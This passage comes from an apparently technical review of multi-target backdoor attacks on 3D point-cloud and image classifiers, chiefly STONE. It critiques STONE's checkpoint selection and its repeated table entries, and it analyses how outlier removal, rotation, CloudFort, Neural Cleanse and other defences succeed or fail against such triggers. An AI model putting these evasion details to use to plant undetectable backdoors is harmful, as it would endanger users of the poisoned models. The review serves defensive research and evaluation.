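A network's accuracy and ASR fluctuate during training, so the reported results depend on which checkpoint the researchers evaluate. Shan and colleagues chose the one with the highest sum of clean accuracy and mean ASR. Nobody in their threat model could select a checkpoint this way, because the victim doesn't know the triggers and so can't calculate the ASR, and the black-box attacker can't choose which checkpoint the victim keeps.

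Selecting the best of many checkpoints also tends to pick one whose score is high partly by chance. If 200 checkpoints had the same underlying score and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would be about 2.7 points above the average, by our calculation. This figure only illustrates the effect and is not an estimate for STONE, because real checkpoints resemble their neighbours and early ones are usually worse.

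Researchers in the field reported results in a similar way long before STONE. *Linked Dynamic Graph CNN* (2019), which presents a point-cloud classifier, reports that earlier researchers published their best test accuracy, and that accuracy after the last training epoch can be about 1 to 1.5 points lower. Goyal, Law and colleagues (2021) measured the difference on ModelNet40 in *Revisiting Point Cloud Shape Classification with a Simple and Effective Baseline*, holding the other training choices fixed.

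| Network | Best checkpoint on the test set | Final model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.7% | 89.0% | 0.7 |
| PointNet++ | 91.0% | 89.8% | 1.2 |
| DGCNN | 90.5% | 90.0% | 0.5 |

These differences concern clean accuracy. Adding the ASR to the criterion biases the ASR in the same way, and it is the measure an attack paper most needs to report accurately.

The STONE paper gives one example of the effect, for PointNet on ModelNet10 with one sphere. The chosen checkpoint has an accuracy of 90.9% and an ASR of 95.6%. Choosing by accuracy alone gives an accuracy of 93.3% and an ASR of 94.2%. A victim who kept the most accurate checkpoint would reduce the ASR by only 1.4 points, and the attack would be considerably harder to notice because the model's accuracy would be within 0.2 points of the unpoisoned model's.

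But the example contradicts the rule. The chosen checkpoint's two figures add up to 186.5, and the other's add up to 187.5, so the other should have been chosen. One of the figures may be misprinted, the two results may come from different training runs, or the rule actually used may differ from the one described.

The paper uses this example to explain why PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet10 is 90.9% in one table and 93.5% in another. However, 93.5% is the accuracy without any poisoning. The corresponding figure for four targets and one sphere is 92.7%, from a model with four times as much poisoned data. The pattern is similar on ModelNet40, where accuracy is 87.9% without poisoning, 86.5% at a total poisoning rate of 1% and 87.8% at 4%.

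More poison is unlikely to improve accuracy, but we think the selection rule could produce this pattern. At 4%, the ASR is probably close to 100% at many checkpoints, so which one has the highest sum depends mainly on accuracy. At 1%, the ASR has more room to vary, and the rule may select a checkpoint with lower accuracy because its ASR is higher.

Goyal and colleagues used a fair procedure to choose the number of passes through the training data. They set aside part of the training set for validation, used it to choose the number, and then retrained on the whole training set for that many passes. In a poisoning experiment, the validation part should also contain poisoned clouds, since the victim doesn't know which clouds are poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a model with a working backdoor would then score up to one percentage point higher on the validation part than an otherwise identical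 model without one (our arithmetic). This procedure could therefore slightly favour the backdoor, so it would not necessarily make STONE's results worse.

### How much does the backdoor reduce accuracy?

In the experiment on the number of targets, unpoisoned PointNet models have accuracies of 87.9% on ModelNet40, 93.5% on ModelNet10 and 98.5% on ShapeNetPart. The poisoned models in that experiment are all within 0.8 points of these baselines, and some slightly exceed them. In the main comparison, at a total poisoning rate of 1%, the single sphere lowers accuracy by 1.4, 2.6 and 0.2 points on the three datasets, and the dual sphere by 0, 0.8 and 0 points (our arithmetic).

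Shan and colleagues extend their conclusion about accuracy to all the architectures, but their tables include no results for unpoisoned PointNet++ or DGCNN models. Accuracies published elsewhere are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on the training procedure. Goyal and colleagues, for example, raised PointNet++'s accuracy from 90.0% to 93.3% by changing only the training and evaluation procedure. A backdoor that lowered accuracy by a point or two would be hard to detect against differences of that size.

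Repeated runs are necessary for the same reason. Goyal and colleagues report spreads of about 0.1 to 0.5 points for most of their accuracies on ModelNet40, and 0.9 for PointNet in one setting. ASRs at low poisoning rates may vary more, because the choice of poisoned clouds also changes between runs. A one-point gap between two networks in the STONE results is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the five-point gap between one and two spheres on ModelNet40 is more likely to be real.

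Lin and colleagues report IU's clean accuracy at the lowest poisoning rate as 69.72% ± 0.30, where the ± 0.30 is the spread across triggers of different visibility, not across repeated training runs with the same trigger.

### Repeated entries in the tables

Several entries in the STONE tables look like copying or calculation errors. For DGCNN with one sphere, the four target ASRs are 100.0%, 97.4%, 100.0% and 96.7% on both ModelNet10 and ShapeNetPart. The datasets have different classes and test sets, so a match to a tenth of a point on every target is unlikely to be a coincidence. The clean accuracies in the two rows differ, at 93.9% and 99.5%. An earlier version of the preprint contains the same repeated ASRs.

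In the experiment on the number of targets, the single and dual designs have identical clean accuracies for one, two and three targets on all three datasets. The unpoisoned baselines should match because they contain no triggers, but these nine pairs should come from models trained on different data. The matches on ShapeNetPart may be uninformative because accuracy on that dataset is almost always 98.5%.

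The six pairs on ModelNet40 and ModelNet10 are harder to explain. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, two independent runs would match to a tenth of a point about one time in seven, and all six pairs would match about once in 100,000 tries (our rough estimate). We think the paper probably reuses one design's accuracies for the other. The two designs' accuracies differ at four targets, by up to 1.1 points on ModelNet10.

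Some of the printed means are also wrong. PointNet's target ASRs average 96.05% on ModelNet10 with one sphere, where the printed mean is 95.6%, and 99.3% on ShapeNetPart with two spheres, where the printed mean is 99.8%. A third mean, for PointNet++ on ShapeNetPart with one sphere, is off by about 0.1 percentage points.

None of these errors would turn a successful attack into a failed one. Without the two repeated DGCNN rows, the mean ASRs for one sphere would still range from 94.4% to 99.1%. But the errors make differences of a percentage point or less unreliable, and they leave it unclear whether anyone measured the single-sphere attack on DGCNN separately for both datasets.

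### What a comparable evaluation would report

A confusion table for each trigger setting would supply most of the missing information. It would list how many inputs of each original class the model assigned to each label, so readers could calculate the ASR under any definition, identify the worst target and count the cross-target errors. Researchers who have calculated an ASR already have the predictions needed for the table, so making it would require no further training. They should also run the same triggered inputs through an unpoisoned model, because an inserted sphere can change a label without any backdoor.

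Evaluations need to vary the target classes more. Li and colleagues made each of ModelNet10's ten classes the target in turn for their single-target attacks, and the success of the clean-label version differed greatly between classes. For a one-to-N attack, researchers could test several random sets of target classes and rotate the classes among the sphere positions. This would show whether a weak result comes from the class or the position.

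Each configuration would need to be repeated in full several times, with newly selected poisoned clouds and a new random starting point for the network each time. Every poisoned model should have an unpoisoned counterpart with the same architecture and training procedure. The researchers would decide in advance how to choose a checkpoint, and the rule would use only data the victim has.

To compare attacks with different numbers of targets, a paper should report the total and per-target poisoning rates and the number of poisoned samples for each target. It should then run two experiments that increase the number of targets until the attack starts to fail, one with the total number of poisoned samples held constant and one with the number per target held constant.

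## Does cleaning or rotating the point cloud stop the attack?

In the experiments described so far, the victims trained on the poisoned clouds without cleaning them. Developers often delete stray points or randomly rotate objects before training, for reasons unrelated to security. Either step could disrupt a trigger made of about ten extra points in a fixed place, so Gao and colleagues designed a different kind of trigger. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024), which presents another attack, describes random rotation as an effective defence against 3D backdoors in general. Shan and colleagues tested STONE against stray-point deletion but not rotation.

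### How outlier removal finds a sphere

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes the most isolated points of a cloud:

1. For each point, find its k nearest neighbours.
2. Average the k distances.
3. Delete the points with the largest averages.

Versions of the method differ in the last step. Shan and colleagues delete a fixed number of points from every cloud. *DUP-Net* (2018), a defence that begins with SOR, uses a threshold instead. According to *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020), the threshold is μ + α·σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances, and the defender chooses α.

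The choice of k determines whether SOR can detect a small sphere. Suppose a ball-shaped object just fits inside the unit cube, and one of STONE's spheres is near a corner. The sphere has a hundredth of the ball's surface area and about a hundredth of its points, so the points are equally close together on both. The table shows the approximate average distances we calculated.

| Neighbours averaged (k) | Point on the ball | Point on the corner sphere |
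|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

With k = 5, all of a sphere point's nearest neighbours are on the same sphere, so its average distance to them doesn't look unusual. The sphere has only nine other points, so a k above nine brings in points from the distant ball and raises the average.

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* tested SOR with k from 2 to 65 against PointBA-I, the single-target attack from which STONE takes its sphere. At k = 65, the ASR on DGCNN fell to 50.51%. The original PointBA-I sphere contains up to 5% of the points, or about 51 of 1,024. If the test used that many, each sphere point had 50 others close to it, which could explain why SOR needed such a large k (our reading). The sphere's position in the middle of the cube, nearer to most objects, could also have made its points harder for SOR to remove.

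### STONE's test on ShapeNetPart

Shan and colleagues tested SOR on ShapeNetPart with 1% of the training set poisoned per target. Without a defense, the attack almost always succeeds in this setting. The table gives their results as percentages.

| Design | k | Points deleted | Mean ASR with 1, 2, 3 and 4 targets | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sphere | 20 | 10 | 15.1, 17.5, 23.6, 20.9 | 96.3–98.3 |
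| One sphere | 15 | 10 | 19.0, 20.2, 21.6, 18.1 | 94.5–98.3 |
| One sphere | 15 | 8 | 100.0, 99.9, 100.0, 99.9 | 98.5–98.6 |
| Two spheres | 20 | 10 | 99.8, 100.0, 99.9, 100.0 | 98.6–98.7 |
| Two spheres | 15 | 10 | 100.0, 99.9, 100.0, 100.0 | 98.7–98.9 |
| Two spheres | 15 | 8 | 100.0, 100.0, 100.0, 100.0 | 98.6–98.8 |

For the single sphere, deleting ten points instead of eight cuts the ASR from almost 100% to about 20%, probably because of how many points the sphere has. Each sphere has 1% of the cloud's points, which is about ten if the clouds have 1,024 points. Shan and colleagues give that count for ModelNet40 but none for ShapeNetPart. If the count is right, deleting ten points can remove the whole sphere, while deleting eight leaves at least two. We think two points in an otherwise empty corner may be enough to trigger the backdoor, which would fit PointNet's max-pooling.

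A pair of spheres has about 20 points, so at least ten remain in every setting the team tried. The test therefore does not show that dual spheres resist outlier removal in general. The second sphere also does not make the first look less isolated. In the example with the ball, the two spheres of a pair are at least 0.45 apart, and the nearest points of the ball are closer than that. We think SOR would rank the points of both spheres as outliers but delete only about half of them.

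Shan and colleagues write that stopping a pair would require a larger k or more deletions than they tried. Their results give little reason to expect a larger k alone to help. With ten deletions, raising k from 15 to 20 lowered the single sphere's average ASR only from 19.7% to 19.3% (our arithmetic).

Even when SOR works, about one attack in five still succeeds. Ordinary mistakes cannot explain this, because the models misclassify at most 5.5% of clean clouds. The paper describes SOR as a step before training and does not specify whether the team also cleaned the test clouds. If they cleaned only the training clouds, the intact sphere could still have pushed some test objects towards a target class. If they cleaned both, some spheres must have partly survived, perhaps on objects with thin parts that were even more isolated than the spheres.

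### What would deleting more points cost?

The dual-sphere results suggest that deleting ten points barely reduces clean accuracy, which stayed between 98.6% and 98.9%, compared with 98.5% for the unpoisoned PointNet in an earlier experiment. The defender deleted the same number of points from the clean clouds in the single-sphere case, so the lower accuracies there must have another cause.

We think the false labels are partly responsible. When SOR removes the sphere from a chair labelled "table", it leaves an ordinary chair with the wrong label. With four targets, up to 4% of the training set ends up mislabelled in this way. The checkpoint could also contribute, if the team again selected it for accuracy and ASR together. If most of the points deleted from a cloud came from one small cluster, a defender would do better to check the label or discard the cloud than to train on the cleaned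 version.

Removing a pair would take at least 20 deletions, about 2% of a 1,024-point cloud. PointNet lost only a few percentage points of accuracy when Qi and colleagues deleted half of each cloud, so 20 deletions would probably reduce average accuracy only slightly. However, SOR selects isolated points, which may include the cord of a lamp or the tip of a wing, so classes with thin parts could lose more accuracy than average. Accuracy could also fall more on real laser scans, where distant surfaces have few points. Shan and colleagues don't report accuracy for more than ten deletions.

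The defender does not know how many points the attacker inserted, so any fixed number of deletions is a guess. With a threshold, the number of deletions varies by cloud, but the defender has to choose α, and a low value deletes more of the object's genuine points.

Random deletion is much less effective. Deleting a random half of the points has about a one in 1,000 chance of removing all ten points of a sphere (our arithmetic). PointGuard, a defence from 2021, classifies many small random samples of the cloud and takes a majority vote. A sample of 64 points misses a ten-point sphere about 52% of the time and a 20-point pair about 27% of the time (our arithmetic), so the samples must be very small for most of them to miss the trigger. This may help explain the criticism in *CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) that PointGuard often lowers accuracy on normal inputs unacceptably.

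### Rebuilding the object after deletion

DUP-Net, a defence against adversarial examples rather than backdoors, adds a second step to SOR. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a neural network called an upsampler turns the thinned cloud into a denser one that should approximate the original object. In *DUP-Net*'s experiments, upsampling alone restored correct classifications, and adding SOR made the defence more robust. Attackers usually design adversarial examples by calculating how small changes to the input affect the output, and SOR's deletion of points blocks that calculation.

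By our reading, this obstacle doesn't affect STONE, because its attacker chooses the sphere's position without calculating anything from the model. DUP-Net's protection would therefore depend on whether SOR removes the whole trigger. If two sphere points survive, the upsampler might add new points around them. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* found that simple gradient-based attacks, which DUP-Net was designed to stop, still worked against it because the upsampler is sensitive to small changes in the points.

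*IF-Defense* (2020) also starts with SOR but then moves the remaining points. A separately trained network estimates the object's surface as an implicit function, a formula that gives the surface's location without listing its points. The defence then adjusts the points' coordinates to minimise two losses, one that pulls them towards the estimated surface and one that spreads them out by increasing each point's distance from its nearest neighbours. The paper reports better results than earlier defences against adversarial attacks on five networks, including PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN.

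Moving the points could work well against STONE. If SOR left two sphere points in a corner and the defence pulled them onto a chair, the points would lose the coordinates that select the label. But the network might treat the surviving points as a small part of the object and preserve them (our reading). Both defences predate the first published backdoor attacks on point clouds, so neither paper tests a multi-target one. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* cites a 2025 defence by Lian, Du and colleagues that applies restoration directly to backdoors, using another type of data to help restore the objects.

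### Rotation can turn one trigger into another

STONE's labels depend on absolute coordinates, and rotating a cloud changes those coordinates. A half-turn about the third axis, through the centre of the cube, moves a point from (x, y, z) to (1 − x, 1 − y, z). By our arithmetic, this moves the published trigger centre (0.95, 0.05, 0.5) to (0.05, 0.95, 0.5), which is another target's trigger, so an attacker who wanted "table" might get "lamp".

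STONE may not share the robustness to augmentation, such as rotation, that Shan and colleagues attribute to the original PointBA-I sphere. In a single-target attack, every sphere in the training set has the same label, so the network can learn to ignore the sphere's position, but a multi-target attack works only if the network uses that position. STONE's formal criterion for surviving pre-processing is that the triggered cloud barely changes, and a half-turn clearly fails it.

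If a developer rotates every training cloud by a random angle about the third axis, each sphere moves around a circle at a fixed height. The four published centres are all 0.64 from the axis, at heights of 0.95, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5. The network could identify the first two targets by height, but the spheres for the other two would share a circle. It could distinguish those two only by the sphere's position relative to the object, such as in front of a chair or behind it. If it could not do this, it would get those two targets right half the time on average, and the mean ASR over all four would be at most 75% (our arithmetic).

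Rotation in all three dimensions would remove the height difference too. Only the distance from the cube's centre would remain, which is 0.78 for the first two centres and 0.64 for the others. We calculate that the highest possible mean ASR would then be 50%, again assuming that the network could not use the object as a reference.

Dual spheres have the same problem. With four targets, their columns stand at the cube's four vertical edges, so a quarter-turn moves each column onto the next. The three available heights allow only three pairs, so at least two of the four targets must use the same pair (our arithmetic). Random turns about the third axis would make those two targets as hard to distinguish as the single spheres at height 0.5.

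These limits assume that the developer scales the clouds before rotating them and does not rescale them afterwards. We calculate that a 45° turn can move the centre of a corner sphere to 1.14 along one axis, which is outside the unit cube. Rescaling the cloud to fit the cube would shrink the object and move the sphere again, by an amount that depends on the object and the angle. We think this would make the triggers less consistent and harder to learn.

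A defender could also rotate only the inputs to the trained model, not the training data. In STONE's distance experiment, the ASR fell to about 5% once the sphere had moved 0.26 or 0.35, depending on how one resolves the misprint. Rotating the cloud by about 24° or 32°, respectively, moves one of the published spheres that far (our arithmetic). The model would also have to recognise the rotated object, which may be difficult if it trained only on aligned ones. A rotation close to a half-turn could replace one false label with another. This would count as a failed attack even though the object was still misclassified, so a test should report accuracy on triggered clouds as well as ASR.

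The available augmentation results are for triggers other than STONE's. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* augmented the training data for PointBA-O, which uses a rotation as its trigger. Random jitter, scaling and shifting left its ASR at about 93%, but all the augmentations together, including rotation, reduced it to 2.17%. The paper does not test rotation against an inserted sphere. For STONE, we think slight jitter would have little effect, while large shifts after scaling could move a sphere far enough to weaken the attack.

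*Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, a CVPR 2026 paper, also tested its own attack, UAtt3D, and the results show how much these defences depend on the trigger type. UAtt3D's evenly spaced points leave no isolated cluster for SOR to delete, and its ASR changed only slightly at any k. With rotation augmentation, the ASR was 91.82%, compared with 92.06% without it. UAtt3D has a single target label, so these results do not show how rotation affects a trigger that encodes several.

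### CloudFort removes one region at a time

Lan and colleagues' defence, CloudFort, corrects the predictions of a backdoored model without training data, clean samples or retraining. The defender cuts the space around the object into eight equal regions and makes eight copies of the cloud, each with one region missing. They repeat this with the cutting planes rotated by 45° about each axis in turn, which gives four groups of eight copies, and the model classifies all 32.

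A clean object should usually keep its label when one region is missing. If the object has a trigger, seven copies in each group should get the target label, and the copy without the trigger should get the true label. CloudFort treats the cloud as triggered if at least three groups contain conflicting labels and few different labels appear overall. It then returns the label whose count is closest to four, because the true label should ideally appear once per group.

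Lan and colleagues tested this against PCBA, Xiang's attack that inserts a cluster of points, using 32 trigger points and eight pairs of source and target classes from ModelNet40. In seven pairs, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 14% on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, and the models classified 75% to 100% of triggered clouds correctly. In the eighth pair, with "car" as the source and "plant" as the target, the attack success rate was still 63% to 94%.

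The researchers attribute this failure to cars and plants having similar features inside the model. To check this, they kept cars as the source and changed the target on PointNet. The ASR was 94% for "plant", 18% for "bathtub" and 6% for "flower pot". However, PCBA chooses a new position for each pair of classes, so the comparison does not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of position.

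CloudFort probably also reduces clean accuracy more than Lan and colleagues suggest. They describe accuracies of 78.9% to 84.8% as no significant loss, but the same three networks scored 89.2% to 92.9% without a defence in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The training procedures differ, so the gap is only a rough guide. A simpler version of CloudFort with one group of eight copies stopped the attack about as well in the seven successful pairs, but was less accurate, at 72.1% to 82.4%.

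Each of these models had one target class. Having several targets should not matter in itself, because any one input contains the trigger for only one of them. The problem is STONE's sphere placement, because if the cutting planes pass through the centre of the cube, they also pass through many of the published sphere positions. The table shows our calculation of the largest share of a sphere that falls inside a single region.

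| Sphere centres | Original planes | Turned about x | Turned about y | Turned about z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | All | Half | Half | Half |
| (0.05, 0.95, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.05, 0.5) | Half | All | All | A quarter |

CloudFort needs conflicting labels in at least three groups to treat a cloud as triggered, but it can remove a whole sphere in only one or two. If half a sphere is enough to activate the backdoor, CloudFort would treat the triggered cloud as clean and return the attacker's label. Dual spheres would be even harder for CloudFort, because no region contains both spheres of a pair. We think this weakness comes from CloudFort's particular settings, because cutting planes at other angles would avoid splitting the single spheres.

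### Detecting triggers by damaging the input

*PointCRT* (2023) detects triggered inputs without removing the trigger. It applies several kinds of damage to a cloud at increasing severity and records, for each kind, the lowest severity that changes the model's label. A second classifier then decides whether the pattern of these numbers is abnormal. The method relies on clean objects tolerating damage similarly across different backdoored models. According to Lan and colleagues, it also needs clean reference samples, so a defender who has only a poisoned dataset cannot use it.

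The paper reports an average AUC above 0.934. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. PointCRT predates both STONE and the multi-target version of IBAPC.

STRIP, an older detector from image research, works on a similar principle. It overlays clean clouds on the suspect one and checks whether the prediction stays the same. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* explains that both methods assume the trigger still produces the target label when the defender damages or covers the object.

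STONE seems to satisfy this assumption for only some kinds of damage. Overlaying another object or deleting random points does not move a sphere in an empty corner, so the label should stay unusually stable. Rotating the cloud might change the label sooner than it would for a clean object. PointCRT records each kind of damage separately, so we think it could use both signs if its second classifier has learned to recognise the combination.

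## Can a defender find or remove a many-target backdoor in a trained model?

Someone who downloads a trained model may never see its training data, so they can't remove poisoned point clouds from it. They can still examine the model using a small set of inputs with trusted labels. A detector tries to determine whether the model has a backdoor and which classes it targets. A removal method changes the model's parameters so that the triggers stop working, ideally without reducing clean accuracy. Researchers designed most of these methods for backdoors with one target class, and some work only if most of the other classes are clean.

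### Searching for a small trigger

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. To make a clean traffic-sign model label every image "stop", a defender would have to change much of each image. If the model has a backdoor for "stop", a small patch is enough, because the attacker's trigger already does this. The defender doesn't know the trigger but can search for the smallest pattern that works.

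The pattern consists of a colour for every pixel, Δ, and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of the original pixel the colour covers:

A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the defender adjusts m and Δ step by step to minimise

Σ L(f(A(x)), t) + λ|m|

The first term is small when the pattern makes the model classify clean images as class t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The defender adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

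This gives one pattern size per class, and the defender looks for sizes that are unusually small. They first find the median size and each class's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). For a class with pattern size s, the anomaly index is

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The defender flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

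Wang and colleagues tested six models, each with one backdoored class. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The method also flagged 23 clean classes in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, so a flag does not prove that an attacker chose that class.

### The outlier test with 1, 4 and 40 backdoored classes

In an invented example, a classifier has 40 classes. Each clean class needs a pattern of 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 pixels, with the clean classes split as evenly as possible among these sizes. Each backdoored class needs 20 pixels, unless all 40 classes have backdoors. In that case the sizes are 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 pixels, with eight classes at each size.

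| Backdoored classes | Median size | MAD | Index of the smallest pattern | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1.3 | No |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 5.4 | Yes, all four |
| 16 | 80 | 40 | 1.0 | No |
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 | No |

With one backdoored class, the index is (100 − 20)/14.8, or 5.4. Adding three more leaves the index unchanged, because the median and the MAD depend on the middle of the list, which clean classes still occupy. With 16 backdoored classes, the median falls and the MAD quadruples, so the index drops to 1.0, although every backdoored class still needs a far smaller pattern than any clean one.

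When all 40 classes have backdoors, every pattern is a fifth of its size in the clean model. The median and the MAD shrink by the same factor, so the index is the same as for the clean model. A defender who knew the usual pattern sizes for this task would notice the difference, but Neural Cleanse compares classes only within a single model.

Wang and colleagues measured this limit by planting a separate trigger for each of several classes.

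| Task | Classes | Most backdoored classes detected | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

STONE's four targets are 10% of the classes in ModelNet40, 25% in ShapeNetPart and 40% in ModelNet10 (our arithmetic). If similar limits applied to point clouds, comparing classes could work on ModelNet40 but would probably fail on ModelNet10. Shan and colleagues discuss only defences that clean the data before training, so we don't know how STONE would fare against a detector that examines the trained model.

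### Patching every class

In the GTSRB experiments, the search for patterns recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored class, even in models with too many targets for the outlier test to flag. A cautious defender can therefore skip the test and patch all the classes.

Wang and colleagues patch a model by "unlearning". They take 10% of the original training data, add the recovered pattern to a fifth of these images without changing the correct labels, and train for one more pass. The model learns that the pattern does not predict the label. When all 43 traffic-sign classes had backdoors, patching every class reduced the mean ASR to 2.83%. They report similar benefits on their other models.

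This is the strongest evidence here that a defender can remove a many-target backdoor. The search was also fairly quick, taking 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube model. At that speed, 40 classes would take about ten minutes (our arithmetic).

One round of finding and removing triggers may not be enough if several triggers lead to the same class, as in an M-to-N attack. In one test, nine identical white squares in different positions all targeted the same class. The first round found and removed only one, but three rounds reduced the ASR of all nine to below 5%.

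The method works less well on large triggers because it measures a trigger's size by the area it covers. On GTSRB, the index fell below the threshold once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image (our arithmetic). IU's noise is faint but covers the whole image, so we expect a search for small patches to capture it poorly.

### Judging each class separately

A detector can also avoid comparing classes. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) start with models that have only two classes, both of which may be targets. An outlier test is useless there because it cannot tell which of two values is unusual.

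Their statistic, expected transferability (ET), uses pairs of images from the same class. The defender finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the first image, then applies the same change to the second. ET is the probability that the model misclassifies the second image too. It can also be written as

ET = ½ + ½ (P_both − P_neither)

P_both is the probability that each image's change works on the other image, and P_neither is the probability that neither does. Pairs in which only one change transfers count as half.

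In a clean model, the smallest change for one image usually doesn't work on another. In an invented example, if the changes transfer both ways in 10% of image pairs and neither way in 60%, ET is 0.25. In a backdoored model, the smallest change is often close to the trigger, which works on both images. If the invented figures are instead 80% and 5%, ET is 0.875. The defender flags the other class as a target if ET is above ½.

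The threshold is fixed, so the number of other backdoored classes doesn't affect it. Xiang and colleagues report excellent performance on six image datasets and say the method can be applied to models with more classes and several attacks.

The threshold rests partly on the observation that clean models stay below ½, because the paper proves this strict upper limit only for a simplified setting with a linear classifier. The argument for backdoored models also assumes that one pattern works on many images. Marksman computes a different pattern for each image, so we think the smallest change for one image might not transfer to another.

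### Removing the backdoors from ImageNet models

Schneider and colleagues tested four removal methods on ResNet-18 models with backdoors targeting all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The defender had 1% of the clean training data, about 12,800 images or 13 per class (our arithmetic), and stopped if clean accuracy fell by more than two percentage points.

- Fine-tuning continues training on the clean images, with a penalty on large parameters.
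- Fine-pruning first removes filters that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the model.
- Neural Cleanse uses a recovered trigger for unlearning.
- Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model as a "teacher", then trains the original to produce similar internal feature maps.

The table shows the percentage ASR before and after each defence. The first three rows are for the coded patches, and the last is for random, unrelated ones.

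| Poisoned images | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| 5,000 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| 8,000 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| 8,000, random patches | 100 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |

No defence reduces the attack success rate by more than ten percentage points, and with 5,000 or more poisoned images most reductions are below one point. The random patches also survive, so the backdoor's resistance doesn't depend on the shared code.

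Neural Cleanse does far worse here than on the traffic signs. In this version, the defender unlearns the trigger that the outlier test picks, which leaves the triggers for the other classes largely untouched. On GTSRB, the defender patched every class, with about 82 clean images per class (our arithmetic) and no two-point limit on lost accuracy. Patching lowered the single-target GTSRB model's accuracy by 3.6 points, more than the two points Schneider and colleagues allowed. Their result therefore shows that the usual procedure fails against 1,000 targets, but not that patching all 1,000 would fail.

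The pruning test may also have been very weak. The team reduced the pruning rate to 0.1% to stay within the accuracy limit. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 filters, so 0.1% is about half a filter (our arithmetic). Unless 0.1% is a misprint, the defence was hardly more than fine-tuning. By comparison, Wang and colleagues had to prune about 30% of the neurons in one layer to remove a single-target backdoor on GTSRB, which lowered accuracy by five points.

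The defences used settings that earlier work had tuned against single-target BadNets patches. Schneider and colleagues tried other settings for fine-tuning and fine-pruning without significant improvement, but they don't report a similar search for the other two methods.

The number of targets is probably not the only reason the backdoors survived. Fine-tuning on clean images also failed against the single-target BadNets models in the Neural Cleanse experiments, where the ASR stayed above 93%. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. Schneider and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that backdoored ImageNet-1K models in general resist these defences. Testing one, ten, 100 and 1,000 targets under the same conditions would show how much the number of targets matters.

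Fine-tuning removes the backdoor more effectively with more clean data. With a higher learning rate, it completely removed the backdoor planted with 2,000 poisoned images, but this required 512,466 clean images, about 40% of the clean training set. Few victims could check that many by hand, and we think those who could might prefer to train a new model on the checked images alone.

### Detecting the coded triggers in use

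Schneider and colleagues also tried the overlay detector STRIP. Its AUC was 0.879 for the coded patch and 0.687 for the blended grid. With false alarms on 10% of clean images, STRIP caught 61% of the patched images and 32% of the blended ones. This is a partial success, because an attacker who needs several attempts would risk exposure. However, at that rate a system that handles a million clean images would raise 100,000 false alarms (our arithmetic).

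SPECTRE, which looks for poisoned images in the training set, is poorly suited to this attack because it removes samples from only one class. It could therefore remove at most 0.1% of the poisoned images.

### IU against newer detectors

Lin and colleagues (2026) tested IU against three of the same removal methods, again with 1% clean data and a two-point accuracy limit. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR by 3.9 to 7.7 points, fine-pruning by 3.6 to 7.8 and distillation by 4.7 to 7.0. At the highest poisoning rate, 0.62%, the remaining ASR was between 84.3% and 87.7%. At that rate the defences weakened IU more than they weakened the visible patches, but not enough to protect a user.

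They also tested three methods that examine one input at a time: STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. SCALE-UP scales the pixel values, while IBD-PSC scales some of the model's parameters, and both then check how consistent the prediction remains. The table gives the AUC at each poisoning rate.

| Detector | 0.16% | 0.39% | 0.62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
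| IBD-PSC | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

IBD-PSC has some success at the two higher rates. At 0.39%, it ranks a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one three times out of four. But its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that are correct, is only 0.05. F1 depends on the alarm threshold, so we think a better threshold might make more use of the ranking.

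Lin and colleagues call the attack undetectable at 0.16%, where IBD-PSC has an AUC of 0.27. That is worse than guessing, and reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.73 (our arithmetic). The triggered images therefore score differently from clean ones, but a defender would need to know whether they score higher or lower, and that changes between 0.16% and 0.39%.

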